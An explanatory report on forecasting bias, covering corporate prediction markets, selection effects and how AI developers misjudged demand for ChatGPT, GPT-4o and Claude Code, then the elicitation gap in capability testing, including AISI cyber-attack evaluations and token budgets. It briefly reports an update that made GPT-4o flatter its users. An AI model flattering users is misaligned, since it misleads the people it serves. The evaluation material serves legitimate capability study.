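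Google's employees were clearly optimistic about deadlines, which depended on their own work. It is less clear that they overestimated how many people would use Google's products, as they should have if people simply overrated whatever their company made. The data are consistent with demand forecasts that were up to about 13 points too high or 5 points too low. Cowgill and Zitzewitz also studied Koch Industries, where selected staff bet on outside events such as commodity prices and elections, and found almost no bias.

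The results on demand bear most directly on which AI capabilities will matter. But Google settled its prediction markets within a quarter, and a typical question was how many users Gmail would have. That is easier to predict than what the public will do with something it has never seen.

### Who was too optimistic

Cowgill and Zitzewitz knew which Google employees worked on which projects, and who their friends were. Project members and their friends made about 10% of the trades. The friends tended to be optimistic. Project members were optimistic by a similar amount, but they varied enough that this could be chance. Both groups seem to have earned slightly less than other traders, although chance could explain that too.

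Longer-serving software engineers at Google's headquarters were less optimistic than other traders and earned more from trading. They knew a lot about Google's work but usually had no part in the project they were betting on, and their trades helped make prices more accurate. This fits Berg's finding that colleagues are better judges of an idea than the person who had it.

Newly hired employees were also more optimistic. Most had come straight from university, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest they mistook the company's goals for forecasts. Google advised teams to set goals they would meet only 65% of the time, so anyone who treated a goal as a forecast would expect too much. An outsider who reads an AI company's published plans could make the same mistake.

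Mood and inexperience seem to have contributed to the optimism, though employees may also have bet on their own deadlines to impress management. When Google's share price rose by 2%, the prices of outcomes that were good for Google rose by 3 to 4 points, but the effect soon disappeared. The optimism also faded over the two and a half years, although employees had just as much reason to impress their managers at the end.

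For its prediction markets on demand, Google asked an expert, such as the product's manager, to divide the possible results into equally likely ranges. The market's average squared error was 27% lower than that of the forecast implied by these ranges, so its typical error was about 15% lower. This doesn't prove that product managers were biased, because a market also reduces noise by combining many people's estimates. The managers may also have put little effort into setting the ranges.

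### Lukewarm support at Ford

In 2010, Ford asked staff in marketing, engineering and design to bet on 48 possible car features, including a built-in vacuum cleaner. A bet on a feature paid off if enough people in a focus group were interested in it at a stated price. Bets were priced about 11 points too high on average, though staff judged the most popular features fairly well. The features they disagreed about seem never to have drawn enough interest for a bet to pay off.

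At Ford, features whose market price implied about a 50% chance of success were more likely to fail than succeed, perhaps because employees who merely liked a feature assumed that customers would pay for it. If this holds for AI companies, an ability that half the staff find promising is much less likely to succeed than that share suggests.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz could follow these markets for only about two weeks. At Ford, betting on success always meant buying, so the high prices could partly reflect a preference for buying over selling. In its summary, *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015), the published version of their study, mentions an optimism bias only at Google. Ford's separate markets on weekly car sales were generally well calibrated.

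### Paying people to be accurate

If people are optimistic because it suits them, a reward for accuracy should make them less optimistic. Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, tested this with 6,594 American firms, most of them small. The firms forecast their own sales for the next three months, and a payments company supplied the actual figures. Founders or chief executives gave about 94% of the answers. The forecasts were 16% too high on average, and only 18% of them came within 10% of the true figure.

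Bloom and colleagues randomly varied the reward for forecasts accurate to within 10%. Among firms that could earn the top reward of $400, the average bias fell by about three quarters. By contrast, rewards have failed to reduce the curse of knowledge. Owners can apparently set aside much of their optimism when it costs them money, and Bloom and colleagues suggest that they may otherwise stay optimistic to motivate themselves, their staff or their investors.

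The rewards had much less effect on accuracy. Each extra $100 raised the chance of coming within 10% by only 0.9 percentage points, because most of the error varied from firm to firm and was not consistently in one direction. The improvement had disappeared by the next survey. Training in forecasting had no measurable effect. An AI company that paid its staff for accurate forecasts might therefore remove most of their shared optimism and still get poor forecasts.

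Forecasts sometimes fail because of how makers choose to sell the product. In *Behavioral Reasons for New Product Failure*, Markovitch, Steckel and colleagues (2014) had 330 graduate students run virtual companies in a business simulation. Overconfident students were more likely to fall short of their sales forecasts, entirely because they set higher prices. Similarly, an AI developer could be right about a feature's appeal but overestimate its use because it offers the feature only in a subscription that few people buy.

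### How choosing creates optimism

*From Noise to Bias* (Feiler and Tong, 2022) showed that people can be too optimistic about a product without being attached to it or having any general bias. This error, called a selection effect, comes from choosing the option with the highest estimate.

Suppose a company can build one of ten features, and that 20% of users would adopt any of them. The team does not know this. Its estimates are right on average, but they scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 10 points. The team builds the feature with the highest estimate. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of ten estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

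20% + 1.54 × 10 points ≈ 35%

After the launch, 20% of users adopt the feature. The team's forecast was too high only because it picked the estimate with the largest upward error, though the team appears to have been carried away by enthusiasm.

The effect grows with the number of features to choose from. The higher of two estimates averages about 26%, and the highest of a hundred averages about 45%. The effect shrinks when the estimates are less noisy. If the ten estimates scattered by only 5 points, the highest would average about 28%.

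In practice, some features are better than others, so suppose that true adoption rates also vary, with an average of 20% and a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of ten estimates is then about 42% on average, and that feature's true adoption rate is about 31%. The team is right to choose that feature, because one picked at random would average only 20%, but it should expect about 31% adoption rather than the estimated 42%.

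Estimates for options at the bottom of the list are too low on average. In the first example, the lowest estimate averages about 5%, although 20% of users would adopt that feature too. A team can therefore overestimate the abilities it promotes and underestimate those it neglects, even if its estimates are unbiased overall. The same would happen if it ranked possible dangers and studied only those at the top.

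In Feiler and Tong's five experiments, people's forecasts were unbiased when they considered products in isolation, but too high for the products they chose to launch. More complicated information made the forecasts noisier and the overestimates larger, even when it was equivalent to simpler information. A second, independent forecast of the chosen product reduced the overestimate considerably. In the example with ten equal features, a second forecast would average 20%, so the mean of the two would be about 28%.

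Under some conditions, people would have earned more by choosing a product at random, because an inflated forecast leads to other bad decisions. Tuck School of Business' *Curb Your Enthusiasm* describes a manager who picks one of five products because she expects it to sell the most, 58,000 units, then plans production, finance and marketing around that number. If the products are about equally good, she gains little by choosing carefully and loses money on the units she can't sell.

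If attachment makes people overrate an option because they have chosen it, they should start overrating it after the choice, whereas selection predicts that they already overrate it beforehand. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* reports four studies in which students and managers behaved as selection predicts.

An outsider who picked the product with the highest of ten noisy estimates would overestimate its success as much as a developer would, so closeness to the product does not cause this error. But developers usually choose which products to launch, so their forecasts for those products can look more biased than forecasts from outsiders who chose nothing. To compare the two groups fairly, researchers would ask both to forecast every candidate before anyone picked one.

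### Forecasts that nobody tests

A company usually doesn't launch a product it expects to fail, so it never learns whether that forecast was right. *The Forecaster's Dilemma* (1995) shows that this makes unbiased forecasts look optimistic, because the company mostly tests the high ones. Forecasters also have a reason to be pessimistic, because everyone can see the money lost when a forecast is too high, but nobody notices the opportunity missed when it is too low.

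These two effects can cancel out, making a pessimistic forecaster appear unbiased. For example, a company might launch any feature with a forecast adoption rate of at least 20%.

| Feature | Forecast | True adoption | Launched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice notes | 45% | 40% | Yes |
| Shared folders | 25% | 30% | Yes |
| Travel planner | 15% | 35% | No |
| Recipe finder | 5% | 25% | No |

The company's forecasts for all four features were 10 points too low on average, and the travel planner would have been more popular than the shared folders. But the company sees results only for the two features it launched, and its forecasts look perfect because the average forecast and the average adoption rate for those two were both 35%.

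Companies sometimes get rid of unwelcome forecasts as well. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers had internal prediction markets closed or restricted after prices pointed to trouble with a project. One of those projects became a well-known failure.

AI models are partly an exception to this problem. A carmaker that rejects a built-in vacuum cleaner sells cars without one, but a general-purpose model can be released with abilities that its developers dismissed or never noticed. If users find these abilities, the developers learn that they were wrong. They learn much less about abilities that they removed or blocked.

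### Outside experts and 559 inventions

To measure forecasts properly, researchers need to know what happened to the ideas that forecasters advised against. *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success* (Åstebro and Koehler, 2007) reports such data for 559 inventions. The Canadian Innovation Centre evaluated ideas for inventors for about $185. Its analysts spent five to seven hours on each idea, rated it on 37 criteria, such as profitability and the risk of technical problems, and gave it an overall grade. Inventors were free to ignore the advice. Researchers later telephoned them to ask whether they had ever sold the invention.

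| Grade | Number of ideas | Share that reached the market |
|---|---|---|
| A: recommended for development | 28 | 71% |
| B: may go forward, but needs more data | 38 | 24% |
| C: go forward, with modest returns likely | 82 | 20% |
| D: doubtful | 341 | 4% |
| E: stop | 70 | 1% |

The analysts ranked the ideas well, so their resolution was good, but their calibration was poor. Åstebro and Koehler counted grades A to C as predictions of success, and 103 of the 148 ideas with those grades never earned any revenue. That is a strict reading of a C, but a statistical model of the analysts' judgments also implied chances of success that were too high.

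When success is rare, forecasters can rank ideas well and still often favour ones that fail. Only 60 of the 559 ideas reached the market. The analysts gave a favourable grade to 45 of those 60 (75%) and to 103 of the 499 failures (21%). There were so many failures that even this fairly low error rate produced more wrong picks than right ones. Someone who predicted that every idea would fail would have been right 89% of the time, compared with 79% for the analysts, but would have identified none of the 60 successes.

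Åstebro and Koehler think the analysts focused on the merits of each idea and gave too little weight to its reference class, the similar past cases whose outcomes can serve as a starting point. The centre had a large library of earlier evaluations, but analysts used it to find a few comparable inventions, not to work out how often inventions succeed. They also rarely learned what happened to the ideas they judged. The senior analyst expected fewer than 10% of ideas to succeed commercially, so the centre knew the odds were poor but did not fully apply them to individual cases.

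These analysts had not invented anything they judged, avoided personal contact with the inventors and earned nothing extra if an idea sold, yet their forecasts were still too high. Åstebro and Koehler compared the analysts' forecasts with outcomes, not with the inventors' own forecasts, so inventors might have done even worse. But the result weakens the assumption that people further from a product are free of its makers' optimism. Outside reviewers who see an impressive demonstration of an AI model could expect too much of it for the same reason, unless they know how often abilities that looked just as impressive came to be widely used.

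## Uses of AI models that their developers did or did not foresee

Google's prediction markets produced prices that researchers could compare with outcomes. For AI products, the evidence comes mostly from interviews in which staff recall what they expected. Hindsight bias can distort those memories, and an executive may enjoy telling a story of accidental success. Forecasts written down or made publicly before the outcome are better evidence, and recollections given within weeks of it are better than those given three years later.

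### The launch of ChatGPT

By 2022, programmers could build OpenAI's language models into their own software through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send text to another and receive a reply. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a version of one of these models, GPT-3.5, with extra training in conversation. The public could use it for free through a web page. OpenAI described it as a "low-key research preview".

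OpenAI had almost given up on ChatGPT. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reports that people who tested an early version were unsure what to talk to it about, so OpenAI tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions instead. Those ran into trouble too, and the company went back to the general chatbot almost as a last resort. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Forbes in a February 2023 article, "None of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

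OpenAI staff bet on how many people would use ChatGPT. The highest guess for the first week was 100,000, according to one employee's account in a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2023) reproduces. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) describes a poll on the company's Slack in which most guesses fell between 10,000 and 50,000. When someone suggested a million, colleagues called it wildly optimistic. The accounts differ on the highest guess, perhaps because they describe different polls, but in both the typical guess was far too low. ChatGPT passed a million users within five days, 20 to 100 times what most people in the Slack poll expected.

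Brockman told The New York Times a year later that, on the eve of the launch, he had predicted it would attract "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes" (quoted on the blog New Savanna, 2023).

Sam Altman, the chief executive, seems to have expected ChatGPT to succeed, but on a smaller scale and for less time than it did. On launch day he wrote that "language interfaces are going to be a big deal, i think", but called ChatGPT an early demo. In January 2023 he said he would have expected about a tenth of the excitement. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from about March 2025, he recalled expecting it to do well when most colleagues did not. But in a podcast from OpenAI (2025), the host remembers Altman telling the staff Christmas party, a few weeks after the launch, that interest would die down.

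ChatGPT kept gaining users after its launch. It had more than 30 million after two months. In *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, Willison considers this figure more reliable than the widely repeated 100 million, which came from an outside estimate of web traffic. A study by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard, quoted by the fact-checking site Lenz, counted more than 100 million weekly users after one year and almost 350 million after two.

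OpenAI also underestimated its revenue, even after seeing the first weeks of demand. In January 2023, Kahn reported on company documents that forecast revenue of $200 million for that year and more than $1 billion for 2024. By December 2024, The Verge put ChatGPT's revenue at $4 billion. The forecast is better evidence than the bets because OpenAI wrote it down in advance and had a reason to aim high, since it was raising money at the time.

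The low expectations affected how OpenAI prepared. Nick Turley, who leads ChatGPT, told The Verge that he would not have launched just before a holiday if he had known how big it would be. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, told Heaven (2023) in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that the team did not think of the model as a completely new risk, since GPT-3.5 was already in use and seemed safe enough. That reasoning considered what the model could do but not how many people would use it, and the audience grew from programmers to tens of millions of people.

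### Why OpenAI's staff guessed too low

Altman and Brockman both say they underestimated GPT-3.5 because they were used to a better model. GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, and staff who had used it saw mostly flaws in GPT-3.5. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026), Brockman calls this his "prediction error". He had been sure that GPT-4 would change the world and could not imagine anyone wanting its predecessor. Teo's *ChatGPT just turned one* reports that Brockman gave a shorter version of this explanation in November 2023, writing that the team had expected the real excitement to come with GPT-4.

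Staff could also have become used to GPT-3.5. Three months after the launch, Agarwal told Heaven that people who work on the models forget how surprising the models can be to others. The curse of knowledge predicts this error. On the night before the launch, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the model ten hard questions and found only about five of the answers acceptable. Mark Chen, now head of research, tells this story as an example of how quickly developers get used to what a model can do.

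Familiarity with GPT-4 does not fully explain why people underestimated ChatGPT, because many who had never used GPT-4 also failed to see its appeal. Programmers had had access to the same basic models for almost a year. OpenAI demonstrated a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier in 2022, and it attracted almost no attention. Brockman says OpenAI had to pay about 200 people to test ChatGPT before its release.

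Results from other early users were more mixed. The team shared a prototype with about 50 friends and relatives, and team member Liam Fedus recalls that about 10% of them used it every day. That is only about five people, so the rate among similar users could plausibly have been from 3% to 22%. But two friends of the team, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. The early use looked like a weak result at the time, but OpenAI later saw it as a sign of lasting appeal.

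The chat format probably made a large difference. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on ChatGPT, told Heaven that ChatGPT scored about the same as earlier models on standard tests but was easier to use and better at working out what people meant. The chat window came from a demonstration OpenAI had prepared for Bill Gates, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023).

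The curse of knowledge could make insiders underrate such an improvement, because people who already know how to get good answers from a model cannot easily see how much an easier format helps everyone else. Suppose OpenAI's staff succeed with 90% of tasks in either format, while newcomers succeed with 10% through the API and 70% through chat. If staff estimate newcomers' success by giving their own rate a weight of 0.4 and the newcomers' true rate a weight of 0.6, they will predict 42% through the API and 78% through chat. They will expect chat to add 36 points when it adds 60.

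But the Microsoft demonstration showed that a chat format was not enough by itself. Anyone could also try ChatGPT immediately and for free, unlike a demonstration on a stage. The format, the extra training and the free access all reached the public on the same day, so the launch cannot show how much each contributed.

ChatGPT was also general-purpose. In its first 24 hours, people used it to debug code, write a cookie recipe, answer medical questions and do homework, and OpenAI could benefit from these uses without foreseeing them. *Nick Turley on ChatGPT*, a summary of a podcast interview, describes a volunteer team that first built prototypes for narrower jobs, such as helping with meetings or writing code. Users kept trying to use each prototype for everything else the model could do, and the team concluded that it should release something open-ended.

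Chance may have played a part as well. ChatGPT spread through screenshots on social media, and its launch coincided with a major AI conference. Jan Leike, who worked on it, told Heaven that the team did not understand why it had gone viral. If only a few launches take off, a low guess can be sensible even if it turns out to be wrong. Suppose 19 out of 20 research previews attract 30,000 users and the twentieth attracts 10 million. Someone who always guesses 30,000 will be right 95% of the time, although the average is about 530,000. The low bets on ChatGPT's first week may therefore have been reasonable. Chance doesn't explain why ChatGPT kept growing for years, since people who came only because of a fad would have left.

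### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. According to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, OpenAI had assumed that nearly everyone would welcome the upgrade, but the change caused the largest user backlash in the company's history. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes Altman's explanation that OpenAI had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways". Turley told Heath (2025), in *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*, that he was surprised by how attached people were to the model. Both men spoke within about a week of the release, while their memories were fresh. Staff had again underestimated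 how much people would want an old model when comparing it with a better one.

OpenAI did not predict what would happen when it took GPT-4o away, even though it knew that users were attached to its models. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes Altman as saying that the company had closely tracked this attachment for about a year. Some of it had also been visible earlier, when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users.

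OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as brainstorming to a new model, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. It said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and it retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users protested again, partly because they found the replacement cold.

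ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to Heath in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next*, so even 0.1% of them would be 700,000 people. The 0.1% figure may understate how many people would have chosen GPT-4o, since free users could not select it after its return. OpenAI may have been roughly right that most people would accept the new model but badly underestimated how strongly the rest would object.

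### How Claude Code began

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can read files, run commands and write code on a user's computer. Its creator, Boris Cherny, described its origins on The Light Cone, a podcast from the start-up investor Y Combinator. In 2024 he wrote a small chat program to learn how Anthropic's API worked. He chose a plain text window because he was working alone and it was easiest to build. He then let the model run commands on his computer and asked it what music he was listening to. To his surprise, it wrote a short script to look up the answer in his music player.

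Boris Cherny's first post about Claude Code inside Anthropic got two likes, according to *Boris Cherny on Claude Code*, a summary of an interview. But soon after he shared the prototype with his team, he found a colleague using it to write code and protested that it wasn't ready. By the end of 2024, so many engineers were using it that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, asked Cherny whether he was forcing them to. Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) also reports that Amodei was surprised.

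Claude Code had succeeded inside Anthropic before its release in February 2025, but outside adoption was slow until new models arrived in May. At release, it wrote only about 10% of Cherny's code. He says Anthropic designs products for the models it expects to have in six months, and in this case the models did improve as he had hoped. His forecast was correct, but he described it after it had come true, and people whose similar forecasts failed have less reason to give interviews about them.

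Cherny also describes underestimating newer models because he remembers the limits of older ones. While he was searching for a memory leak by hand, a colleague asked Claude Code to find it, and it did so faster than he could. He says he has to keep relearning this because part of his thinking is still six months out of date. Long experience with a stronger model can mislead developers too, as it did at OpenAI, where it led staff to underrate a weaker one.

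According to Fortune (2026), people with no programming background later used Claude Code to book theatre tickets, file taxes and monitor tomato plants, and Anthropic then built a version for them, called Cowork, in about a week and a half. Cherny says he develops the product largely by watching what people already try to do with it. For example, when users began writing files of instructions for the model to read, Anthropic built support for them into the product. This approach reduces the need to predict uses, but it works only after people have the product.

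### Other surprises, and Google's delay

OpenAI's staff were surprised again in 2025, when ChatGPT gained a much better image generator. Turley said on the OpenAI podcast that the team had expected people to like it, but it was one of about 20 things they were launching. About 5% of India's internet users tried it in one weekend. Chen, who was also surprised, thinks people valued getting the picture they wanted on the first attempt, without having to choose the best of several. Turley compared the episode to the launch of ChatGPT, which suggests that the first surprise did not enable the team to predict the second.

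Google's delay in releasing a chatbot is weaker evidence of misjudgment. Google and other large companies had similar technology before ChatGPT, but The New York Times reported that they were wary of rogue chatbots and of economic and legal trouble. Google reportedly declared a "code red" after ChatGPT succeeded. The delay does not show that Google expected little demand for a chatbot, because a company may hold a product back when it expects the effects to be large.

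### Products that developers expected too much of

Overestimates leave fewer records, but OpenAI's expert chatbots are one example. In autumn 2022 the company put aside its general chatbot, the product it most underestimated, to concentrate on these specialised ones. Forbes reported that they failed to catch on even among OpenAI's own staff, and according to Kahn, the company lacked the right data to train them. OpenAI had ranked them above the product that succeeded. A general tendency to expect too little would not explain this, because the company expected too much of the specialised chatbots while underestimating the general one.

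Turley made a clearer forecast in December 2024, when he told The Verge that he would be "very surprised" if ChatGPT still looked like a chatbot a year later. OpenAI wanted it to become an agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision. In September 2026, Brockman was still describing how OpenAI would have to move a billion users from chatting with the system to giving it tasks. OpenAI had substantially redesigned ChatGPT by then, so the change Turley predicted may have been underway but taking longer than he expected.

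Greater intelligence has also mattered less to ordinary users than some staff expected. Several OpenAI employees told Palazzolo, Muppidi and Efrati of The Information that most ChatGPT users did not seem to care about improvements in the model's intelligence, or about its new ability to do in-depth research and calculations. One employee said that in earlier years every big upgrade had brought a surge in use because people easily found ways to benefit. The change worried the staff who noticed it, which suggests they had expected the old pattern to continue.

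OpenAI cancelled its video generator, Sora, which Brockman called amazing technology that the company could not make a priority when computing power was scarce. Without a record of how many people OpenAI had expected to use Sora, the cancellation does not show that the company's forecast was too high.

### Errors in both directions

| What developers expected | What happened | Error | Quality of the record |
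|---|---|---|---|
| Most guesses for ChatGPT were 10,000 to 50,000 users | A million in five days | Too low | Reported two years later |
| Interest in ChatGPT would die down | Over 100 million weekly users after a year | Too low | Recalled over two years later |
| OpenAI's 2024 revenue would pass $1 billion | About $4 billion | Too low | Written in advance |
| Expert chatbots would do better than a general one | They failed to catch on | Too high | Described within months |
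| ChatGPT would stop looking like a chatbot by the end of 2025 | The change took longer | Too high | Published in advance |
| Nearly everyone would welcome GPT-5 in place of GPT-4o | A backlash, and GPT-4o's return | Too high | Described within days |
| Few at Anthropic showed interest in Claude Code | Engineers adopted it rapidly | Too low | Recalled over a year later |
| People would like the new image generator | 5% of India's internet users tried it in a weekend | Too low | Recalled within months |

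Five of these eight errors were underestimates and three were overestimates, but the ratio does not show how often developers err in each direction. The cases come from two very successful companies, and most are known because something surprising happened. The first, second and fourth cases also concern the same product decision. Of the two forecasts that the companies or their staff recorded in advance, one was too low and the other too high.

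In these cases, OpenAI's staff repeatedly gave too much weight to how capable a model was and too little to how easy or pleasant it was to use. ChatGPT was no better than earlier models on standard tests, and GPT-4o was worse than its replacement in most ways, yet people wanted both. This roughly fits the curse of knowledge, since developers underrated ChatGPT and the image generator, which impressed newcomers at the first attempt, and overrated advanced research abilities, which users have to learn to apply. But this pattern comes from looking back at a few famous cases, and it needs testing on less famous ones, such as the other things OpenAI was launching alongside the image generator.

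## The elicitation gap

The bets on ChatGPT were forecasts of how people would use a model. Developers also need to know what a model can do, and the answer depends partly on who tests it and how. A model that fails a task may succeed with clearer instructions, more time or repeated attempts.

Elicitation draws out a model's best performance, and the elicitation gap is the part that a test missed:

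elicitation gap = (result someone else could get from the model) − (result the test got)

In the invented example of a model that identifies authors, the company's testers got 4 right answers out of 100 and a user with more writing samples got 70, so the gap was 66 points. A user who pasted in a single sentence might have scored lower than the testers, making the gap negative. The same test can therefore underestimate what a skilled, well-funded criminal could do and overestimate what most customers will manage.

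If the model cannot identify authors with any prompt, tool or number of attempts, it lacks the ability and there is no elicitation gap. A team that never thought to test for this ability has no result that better prompts could correct, so it needs a longer list of things to test.

A test record doesn't distinguish an elicitation gap from a missing ability, because both appear as failures. METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, suggests sorting failures by how easily someone could fix them. Some failures are spurious, such as when the testing software cuts off the instructions or the model refuses on ethical grounds. Others are real, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept. Tradeoffs fall in between, because fixing them helps with some tasks and harms others. For example, a model told to check every step may make fewer mistakes but run out of time. METR recommends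 fixing spurious failures or counting them as successes, but it describes its scheme as informed guesswork that it has not tested experimentally.

### Prompts, tools and scaffolding

The easiest way to change a result is to reword the prompt. Anthropic's *Evaluating AI systems* reports that relabelling the options from (A) to [A], or adding a space, can change accuracy by about 5% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. These changes add no information about the question, so their effect is mostly noise.

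Asking a language model to reason step by step can improve its answers. The model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the earlier ones, so writing down intermediate results can help it with later steps. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives "Let's solve this step by step" as a typical instruction. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues at the University of Tokyo and Google found that a similar sentence raised an OpenAI model's accuracy on one set of arithmetic problems from 18% to 79%. Developers have since trained many models to reason this way without being asked, so the instruction now adds less.

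Tools let a model do things it cannot do by writing alone, such as calculating exactly with a programming language, running its own code on a command line, or looking up recent facts on the internet. Scaffolding organises this work over many steps. A simple version, ReAct, lets the model take an action, see the result and repeat.

More elaborate scaffolding doesn't always do better. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither Anthropic's Claude Code nor OpenAI's Codex gave models a longer time horizon than METR's default scaffolding did. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR tested only two models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, but the result suggests that developers' own software gives them little advantage in drawing out a model's abilities.

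### Longer runs

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and testers usually stop a run after a set number of them. This limit can greatly affect the results. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, estimated the length of hacking task that the most advanced models could complete 80% of the time. It was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million.

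A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. AISI's test The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company's network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on simulated attacks and found no budget at which they stopped improving.

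A single run costs too little to explain why testers set low limits. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, found that a run with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. But reliable results need many tasks and several runs of each. The success rate also rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled, so each further gain cost twice as much as the last. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

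Extra computing helps much less on some tasks than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Scores in advanced mathematics and command-line work kept rising well beyond the usual budgets. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program.

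The gap also varies between models. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared results on security challenges with and without a limit of 80 cents per attempt. Removing the limit raised Claude Opus 4.8's success rate by 18.8 points and DeepSeek v4 Flash's by 10.3. GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6 points, because it had already finished most of the challenges it could solve. Adding the same number of points to every score would not correct for these differences, so a low limit can harm resolution, by ranking models wrongly, as well as calibration.

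AISI also found that newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones. So a developer that estimates the gap from last year's model and applies that estimate to this year's will probably correct by too little.

### Repeated attempts

Someone who can try a task many times needs the model to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

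1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a model solves a task 5% of the time, the chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 8%, so the chance of at least one success is about 92%.

| Attempts | Chance of a success if each has a 5% chance | Chance of a success if each has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

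A team that tries the first task five times has a 77% chance of seeing only failures. The team may conclude that the model can't do the task, even though a determined user could almost certainly get the model to do it.

A model that averages a 5% success rate across 100 tasks might have a 5% chance of solving each one, or it might always solve the same 5 and never solve the other 95. In the second case, it would still solve only 5 after fifty attempts at each task. Testers have to repeat individual tasks to find out which case applies.

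Repeated attempts also help only someone who can recognise the right answer. After 50 attempts, the user in the first example has an average of 2.5 right answers and 47.5 wrong ones. A burglar trying 50 door codes knows at once when one works, but a chemist with 50 recipes may have to make and test each product. Even a fairly good check can mislead. If it accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones, the first answer it accepts has only about a 34% chance of being right (0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10)).

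McFadyen and colleagues compared models that received feedback on whether each submission was right with models that received only confirmation that their answer had been saved. The correctness feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. Such feedback is often realistic in programming, where programmers can run tests. For the expert questions, it depends on an answer key, which someone with a real question doesn't have.

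In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) measured how much someone could gain by always choosing well between models and attempts. They ran each of 21 models ten times on each question from 16 benchmarks.

| How the answer is chosen | Average score | Average cut in errors |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's best single model | 82.4% | – |
| The best model for each question | 88.8% | 54% |
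| The best of one answer from every model | 91.7% | 66% |
| The best of ten answers from every model | 95.2% | 82% |

The 82% in the paper's subtitle, which says that benchmarks "miss 82% of model performance", is the reduction in errors. The average score rose by less than 13 points. The last two rows assume a free, perfect judge. With ten answers from each of 21 models, this judge finds the right answer if any of the 210 contains it. A real judge would miss some, so the figures are an upper bound on the gain from choosing among these answers. The average cost, excluding the judge, rose from 17 cents to $9.34, about 55 times as much.

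Some of the improvement is probably luck. GPQA Diamond, one of the 16 benchmarks, consists of science questions with four options each, and the perfect judge scored 100% on it. Among 210 answers to a question, the right option will nearly always turn up even if the models are guessing.

In the second row, Fowler and colleagues did correct for the selection effect of picking the model with the best average over ten attempts. Without that correction, the estimated score on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, would have been 53.6% instead of 49.1%.

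The gains in the second row come from using different models for different questions, many of them from rival companies. A developer that tests only its own model will not see what a user could do by combining it with others.

### Further training

Further training can change a finished model's results more than any prompt can. In 2024, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as fixing servers and answering research questions. The raw model, trained on a large body of text but not to follow instructions, succeeded 5% of the time. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, succeeded 30% of the time. The improvement was comparable to the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in METR's most sophisticated scaffolding.

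METR then tried to improve the agent itself by adding tools and better prompts. It also had the model propose eight actions at each step, and a second model, trained on human ratings, picked one. Success rose to 38%, but the 8-point gain could have been chance. METR took this as tentative evidence that no one could easily get much better performance from a well-trained model.

METR explained why its figures could be too high or too low. It may have exaggerated the gains by choosing some tasks because a similar agent sometimes succeeded at them, and by spending only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. But it could train GPT-4 only through a limited OpenAI service, and full access might have produced larger gains. The experiment also predates models that make good use of tens of millions of tokens, so its 8-point figure is a poor guide to the gap today.

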